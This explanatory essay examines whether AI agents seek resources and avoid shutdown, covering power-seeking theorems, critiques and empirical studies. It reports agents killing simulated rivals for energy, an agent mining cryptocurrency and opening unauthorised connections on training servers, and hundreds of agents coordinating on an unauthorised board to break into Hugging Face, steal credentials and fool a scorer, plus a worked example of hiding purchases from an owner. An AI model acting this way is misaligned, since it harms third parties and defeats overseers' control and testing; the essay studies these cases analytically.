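Developers don't choose an agent's rewards at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore considered only goals consistent with an agent's training, meaning those under which everything the agent did in training was the best thing to do.

An agent's behaviour in training can fit several goals equally well. In the game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

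Krakovna and Kramar put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Training places no restrictions on the rewards of the new states, so they can swap these rewards freely. Take any goal that favours shutting down, and exchange the reward for being shut down with the reward of some state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent gets the shutdown reward once, but it can collect the other again and again, so it now prefers to carry on. If $n$ states can play this part, at least

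$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the goals favour carrying on. With nine such states, that is 90%.

A state counts towards $n$ only if the discounted number of visits to it is greater than one, so $n$ also depends on the planning horizon. Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to reach a state and can then stay there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted visits add up to about 1.35, so the state counts. With $\gamma = 0.8$, they add up to about 0.07, so it doesn't. More states count when the agent is more patient, which gives it more states worth staying switched on for.

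Some of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar state are strong. They assume that no reward is negative, but an agent facing a future of repeated penalties might prefer to shut down. They also assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals consistent with it. In CoinRun, one such goal is to reach the coin in training levels and jump into a pit everywhere else, but an agent seems much less likely to learn this than to learn to go to the end of the level. The result also concerns only shutdown, so an agent that avoids shutdown may still not try to acquire more machines.

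### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues, besides the general one about agents that also care how they get what they want. The first is that their results are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and he finds no extended argument leading from there to gathering resources. They use "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. The document example supports his point about resources, because with 30 hours left, the agent keeps more options open by leaving the second machine alone.

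Thorstad also argues that if the theorems identified a danger, it would be too easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it might do nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably reply that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But if so, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent would do, and the original argument relied on that number.

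This seems to be his most damaging objection, because it applies whenever someone counts outcomes without checking whether the agent cares about the differences between them. It does not affect the calculation for an agent that wants more documents, because that calculation does not count outcomes. But that calculation also supports no conclusion about most goals.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these acts would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Krakovna and Kramar's approach partly answers this by ruling out rearrangements that conflict with training. Thorstad would presumably reply that a system trained on a vast range of human writing meets few situations as unfamiliar as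 the ones they consider, and he argues that broad training makes wildly wrong goals less likely. How much less likely depends on the training method, and neither side can settle that by proof.

### Long-term planning agents and short tests

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents, not only those trained by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They think testing is unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They would therefore have the law forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

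The document example shows the incentive to deceive in a simple form. If the agent has 100 hours left and a 20% chance of being shut down by its owner for buying a machine, it expects 1,280 documents from one purchase. If it could hide the purchase completely, it would expect 1,600. Hiding the purchase therefore gains it up to 320 documents, and more if it has longer to use the machine. Thorstad would point out that an agent that wanted to be honest with its owner would have a reason to give up those extra documents.

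A test could also miss the tendency without any deception. In repeated 30-hour trials, the agent would process 300 documents each time and never use the second machine. Given 100 hours, the same agent would begin by buying two. The tester could discover this by running longer trials, or perhaps by telling the agent that it had more time. A more capable agent might realise it was being tested, which is harder to deal with.

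*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously rather than by their planning. Autonomy in this sense is closer to how long a system runs than to how far ahead it plans, so the two approaches would treat some systems differently. A spam filter that runs unattended for ten years has a lot of autonomy but almost no planning horizon. A program that makes a forty-year plan in one second, and then waits for a person to approve it, has a long planning horizon but little autonomy.

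Autonomy is easier to observe than a planning horizon. A regulator can check how long a system runs without help, and METR's method estimates what tasks it can complete, but an observer has to infer the planning horizon from the agent's choices because no instrument measures it. Suppose an agent is known to want as many documents as possible, faces no risk of being stopped and discounts at a constant rate. If it buys a second machine when the purchase takes 20 hours but refuses when it takes 30, the weight it gives to an outcome must halve over a delay of between 20 and 30 hours. If the observer is unsure of the agent's goal, the same refusal could mean that the agent looks only a short way ahead, that it already has enough, or that it expects its owner to object.

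## Resource use by language-model agents

An agent's decision to buy the machine is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have calculated that the purchase would pay for itself. But its instructions may have suggested buying, its training may have rewarded purchases, or it may be imitating the many growing businesses it has read about. Researchers can now try to tell these reasons apart in language-model agents, in which a language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing again. By 2026, such agents had earned money, killed simulated rivals for energy, mined cryptocurrency and stolen login credentials, though the reason is much clearer in some of these cases than in others.

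### Running a shop

In the simplest cases, gaining resources is the agent's assigned task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered products from wholesalers by email, set prices, and directed a second agent that restocked the machine and collected the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

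Nine models each made five attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. Four models averaged less than the $500 they started with, including GPT-4o at $335. An agent that did nothing would have $300 after 100 days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, was still unreliable. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived, decided that the business had failed, and declared it closed after about 18 simulated days. It tried to contact the FBI when its account was still being charged the daily fee.

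In the run with the highest net worth, the agent accumulated more and more stock, apparently by mistake. When the vending machine ran low, the agent ordered new goods instead of using those already in storage. Backlund and Petersson describe this as a degree of mismanagement, though it did not lower the score, because unsold goods counted at full wholesale price. Someone who saw only the growing stock could easily have mistaken it for a strategy of general accumulation.

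These results measure an agent's ability to make money. Backlund and Petersson chose the task partly because many hypothetical AI disasters require an AI that can acquire capital. But an agent that makes money when its job is to run a shop may have no tendency to seek money when its job is to process documents. Most of the models tested also date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

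Newer tests involve larger businesses or run for longer. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, a variant in which competing agents each run one machine, and tests based on supermarkets and online stores. It also points out that a final score reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. For the same reason, the score can't show whether the agent wanted the money for anything.

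### Working within a budget

Other researchers have given language models a fixed budget, much as the agent theorists of the 1990s did with their agents. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model $10,000 in the prompt to spend on answering 500 questions. The prompt includes the price of a web search and has the model decide whether to search for help with the current question. One version also includes the number of searches the model can still afford, while the other leaves the model to work this out.

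The price of a search varies from nothing to $10,000. If it is $X$, and the model has already made $n$ searches, the number it can still afford is

$$\frac{10000 - Xn}{X},$$

rounded down. At $20 or less, the model can search on every question, so a larger budget would be worth nothing to it. At $50, it can afford only 200 searches for 500 questions, and it should save them for the questions it is least likely to answer correctly by itself. At $10,000, it can search once. A model that managed its budget well would therefore become more selective as the price rose, but it would have no need to do so below $20.

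In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each task had a strict budget and the tools had different prices. Strong models frequently overspent, even when they received an update on their spending after every call, because they repeated failed calls and explored unproductive options. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a "Budget Tracker" that shows the agent, before each step, how many calls to each tool it has used and how many remain. The tracker is meant to let a model adapt to a limit without further training.

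The agents in this case seem to have exceeded their budgets through waste, although it may look as if they were taking more than their share. An agent gains nothing by making the same failed call six times. Omohundro expected that the reasoning that leads an agent to gather resources would also make it use them efficiently, so frequent waste is some evidence that these models were not reasoning about their budgets that way.

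These studies are limited as evidence about acquisition because they fix the budget. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* offers only a web search, so a model that would have requested more money had no way to do so. Similarly, a robot in Tileworld that would have benefited from a faster processor had no way to get one.

### Energy in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language-model agents more freedom, placing them on a grid with scattered energy sources. They based the setup on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents with simple rules competed for food. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. An agent gained 50 units by moving onto an energy source and died if it ran out of energy. In most of the experiments, the agents had no assigned task.

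Alone in this world, GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy over 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This surplus may not reflect a general tendency to accumulate resources, because an agent collects energy simply by walking onto it and GPT-4.1 had little else to do. The prompt also did not specify when the run would end, so a large reserve may have seemed sensible.

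When many agents shared the grid, they could also reproduce, which used 150 units, until there were 60 of them. Once the population reached that limit and energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. One would expect agents with a satiable goal to stay put and agents with an unlimited goal to keep exploring, yet the two models had the same instructions.

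The most striking results came from a test in which two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, in a world with no energy sources. Each could share its energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy. In a second version, Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, with the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing | The same, with the "game" sentence |
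|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have a genuine survival instinct, probably absorbed from human writing. This is hard to establish because they told every agent in the prompt that it could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, and the form that the agent filled in at each step had a line for naming a target. They tried milder wording in preliminary tests and got similar results, but attacking was still on the list of actions. However, five of the eight models never attacked, so the suggestion alone was not enough to cause attacks.

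The samples also seem to be small, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect and six of the twelve trials were going to include an attack anyway, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

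It is also unclear what the energy was for. Killing the other agent gave the survivor at most 20 units, enough for about 20 more steps if it stayed still. The agents could see only a small area around them, so they may have killed to gain time to find food. But they had no task that living longer would have helped them complete. Either survival was itself the goal, although nobody had assigned it, or the models were continuing the kind of story the prompt had begun.

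A further experiment did give the models a task, to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always followed the instruction. When the path crossed a poison zone, four models followed the instruction only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always did.

If an agent wants to survive only so that it can collect the treasure, it should cross the poison when there is no other route. An agent that refuses might value its survival more than the treasure. But the prompt also included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon be fatal, so the agent might have expected to die before reaching the treasure. In either case, the result gives little support to the idea that more capable models care more about staying alive, since three of the stronger models were the most willing to cross the poison.

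### Mining cryptocurrency on training servers

In these simulations, the researchers had listed the ways to gain resources. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the development of an AI agent called ROME, reports a case in which nobody had listed them. A firewall flagged traffic from the developers' training servers that resembled cryptocurrency mining, along with attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but when they checked their own logs, they found that the times of the alerts matched episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code.

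According to the paper, an agent used graphics processors intended for training to mine cryptocurrency. An agent also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which the developers considered the most striking instance. Neither action was requested in a prompt or necessary for the assigned tasks.

Money is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that mines cryptocurrency is closer to Omohundro's prediction than one that earns money from a vending machine. But mining exchanges computing power for money. The agent has less computing power left for its task, and it benefits only if it can spend the money on something more useful to it.

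*Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase could mean that the agent wanted money as a means to an end, or only that mining was a by-product of its other activity. The paper does not identify any purchase or plan the money would have served, count the mining episodes, or quote the agent's reasoning, so other explanations are possible. For example, an agent practising computer security might start a mining program because it needed something suspicious to investigate.

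It is unclear which model was responsible. The account appears in the paper's section on collecting training examples for ROME, many of which other language models had produced. Yet the paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which came after that stage. The incident is good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without being told to, but weak evidence about why.

### The attack on Hugging Face

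Much more is known about the agents' reasoning in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way.

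OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared board. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents obtained login credentials, private datasets, database records and private code. They also took over computing capacity rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it to reach the internet and stage the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and adds that they were running with reduced safeguards.

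METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Its investigators used AI systems to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
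| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are plan-specific acquisition. An agent that could not honestly complete its task planned to fool the scorer, and it needed information to do that. The third is closer to general accumulation, because credentials and computers have many uses. At least 63 of the 100 agents must have had both the first and third reasons. These figures are rough, because METR's investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully.

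The agents did not always have a clear idea of how the attack would help them. METR found that many were hoping to find something interesting to share. One reasoned that gaining general capabilities might be useful to its peers. This is general accumulation in a loose sense, but these agents had not calculated that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

Much of the effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out what their flags should be. They held them back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed at once. They had greatly overestimated $B$, the benefit term in the earlier inequality, for what they were trying to get. An agent can therefore seek resources that are no use to it because it is mistaken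 about the world.

Some agents also gave resources away. Each had a limited budget for its task, and experiments on the scorer sometimes required an agent to end its own run early or risk breaking it. Agents volunteered for these experiments when they believed they had already spoiled their chances. One still had a very large budget left and hesitated, but eventually reasoned that its "own utility [was] maybe already near zero". In effect, it had decided that using the rest of its budget on its own task would add almost nothing to its utility. It also gave some weight to how that budget could help the other agents.

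The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Such concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join, and another dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after a fellow agent objected. Thorstad argued that modern models care about more than their assigned goal, citing GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, to harm people for the sake of a cure. Most of these agents could also see the objection to what they were doing, but it rarely stopped them.

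The investigation had several limitations. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and it found that they made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were describing. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR states that the report mentions any removal important to its conclusions. The agents were also a select group, because most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started never joined the message board.

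### Competing explanations

If an agent acquires resources through instrumental reasoning, it should seek them when it believes they will help and stop when it believes they will not. The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern best. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so they had the most to gain from cheating. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the programs it had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of budget.

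These agents were reasoning towards a passing score. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which is true if the goal was to find out whether the agents could exploit a particular flaw. If the goal was to pass, they were pursuing it very persistently. Bostrom's argument requires only that an agent have some final goal, and it applies equally to a goal the agent's designers did not intend.

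Imitation is a better explanation for some of the behaviour in the simulated world. An agent that reasons only about gains and losses should act the same under the same rules whether or not it is playing a game, while one that is continuing a familiar kind of story might act differently. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked less often when the prompt mentioned a game, as expected from imitation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change. Masumori and Ikegami suggest instead that GPT-4o's attacks declined because it had treated the original situation as a real threat to its survival. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the word "game" may also have changed how the model understood its goal.

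Training could also have rewarded acquisition directly or by accident. *Let It Flow* began with a standard training method called REINFORCE, which adjusts an agent in the direction

$$\nabla J = E\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is everything the agent did in one episode, $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the whole episode, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent would act that way. When an episode earns a reward, the method makes every action in it more likely, including actions that contributed nothing. An agent that happened to mine cryptocurrency while fixing a bug could therefore become slightly more likely to mine again.

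Over many episodes, these accidents should cancel out. Suppose an agent mines in 10% of its episodes and completes its task half the time whether it mines or not. Mining will then appear in 10% of the successful episodes, so training should not make it more common. If the agent succeeded in 60% of the episodes with mining and 50% of those without, mining would appear in almost 12% of the successes, and training would gradually make it more common. According to the paper, mining was not necessary for the tasks. This counts against the explanation that mining helped the agent succeed, but mining could still have become more common by chance. The developers later changed the method to give credit to shorter stretches of an episode.

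Rewards are a more promising explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. If training repeatedly rewards an agent for passing tests, and cheating sometimes works, the agent is likely to learn to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI has reported that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May 2026. If those agents earned higher rewards, training would have reinforced their use of the boards. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

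Finally, an agent can get the idea of acquiring resources from its prompt. This largely explains why agents earned money in Vending-Bench. In the simulated world, the list of available actions included killing for energy. Prompting does not seem to explain the mining, since no prompt asked for it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's instructions did not suggest an attack, but messages from other agents did, and a quarter of the 100 agents had an assignment from another agent. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated the messages from other agents as legitimate instructions.

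Several of these causes can act together. For example, training might give an agent a strong drive to pass tests, another agent might point it towards some credentials in a message, and the first agent might then correctly reason that the credentials would help it pass.

### Longer tasks and more acquisition

None of these studies gave the same agent the same goal with different amounts of time and measured what it gathered. They therefore can't show whether longer tasks lead to more acquisition, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

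In Vending-Bench, all the main models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, and on average every model eventually stopped selling anything. This decline seems to reflect the difficulty these older models had in keeping track of a long task, rather than a decision that new stock would have too little time to pay for itself.

In the Hugging Face incident, some agents had budgets large enough to run for several days, and METR considers this one of the conditions that made their ambitious projects possible. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to another agent with the same task because that agent had a much larger budget left. Agents looking for volunteers for risky experiments often approached those that were about to run out of budget. Both practices are consistent with reasoning about planning horizons, since an agent with little time left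 loses less by giving it up. But the agents also had impossible tasks and hundreds of collaborators, so their large budgets may have mattered mainly by giving them time to carry out plans they would have formed anyway.

The document-processing example suggests a more direct test. A researcher could tell an agent that it has either 30 or 100 hours, and that its owner wants either exactly 300 documents as soon as possible or as many as it can process. In all four versions, the agent could spend 20 hours getting a second machine. An agent that reasons well about instrumental goals would get the machine only when it had 100 hours and was asked to process as many documents as it could. An agent that imitates growing businesses might buy it in every version, and one that has learned never to make purchases without permission would not buy it in any. To find out how much the prompt matters, the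 researcher could repeat the test without mentioning the machine and let the agent find the offer itself.
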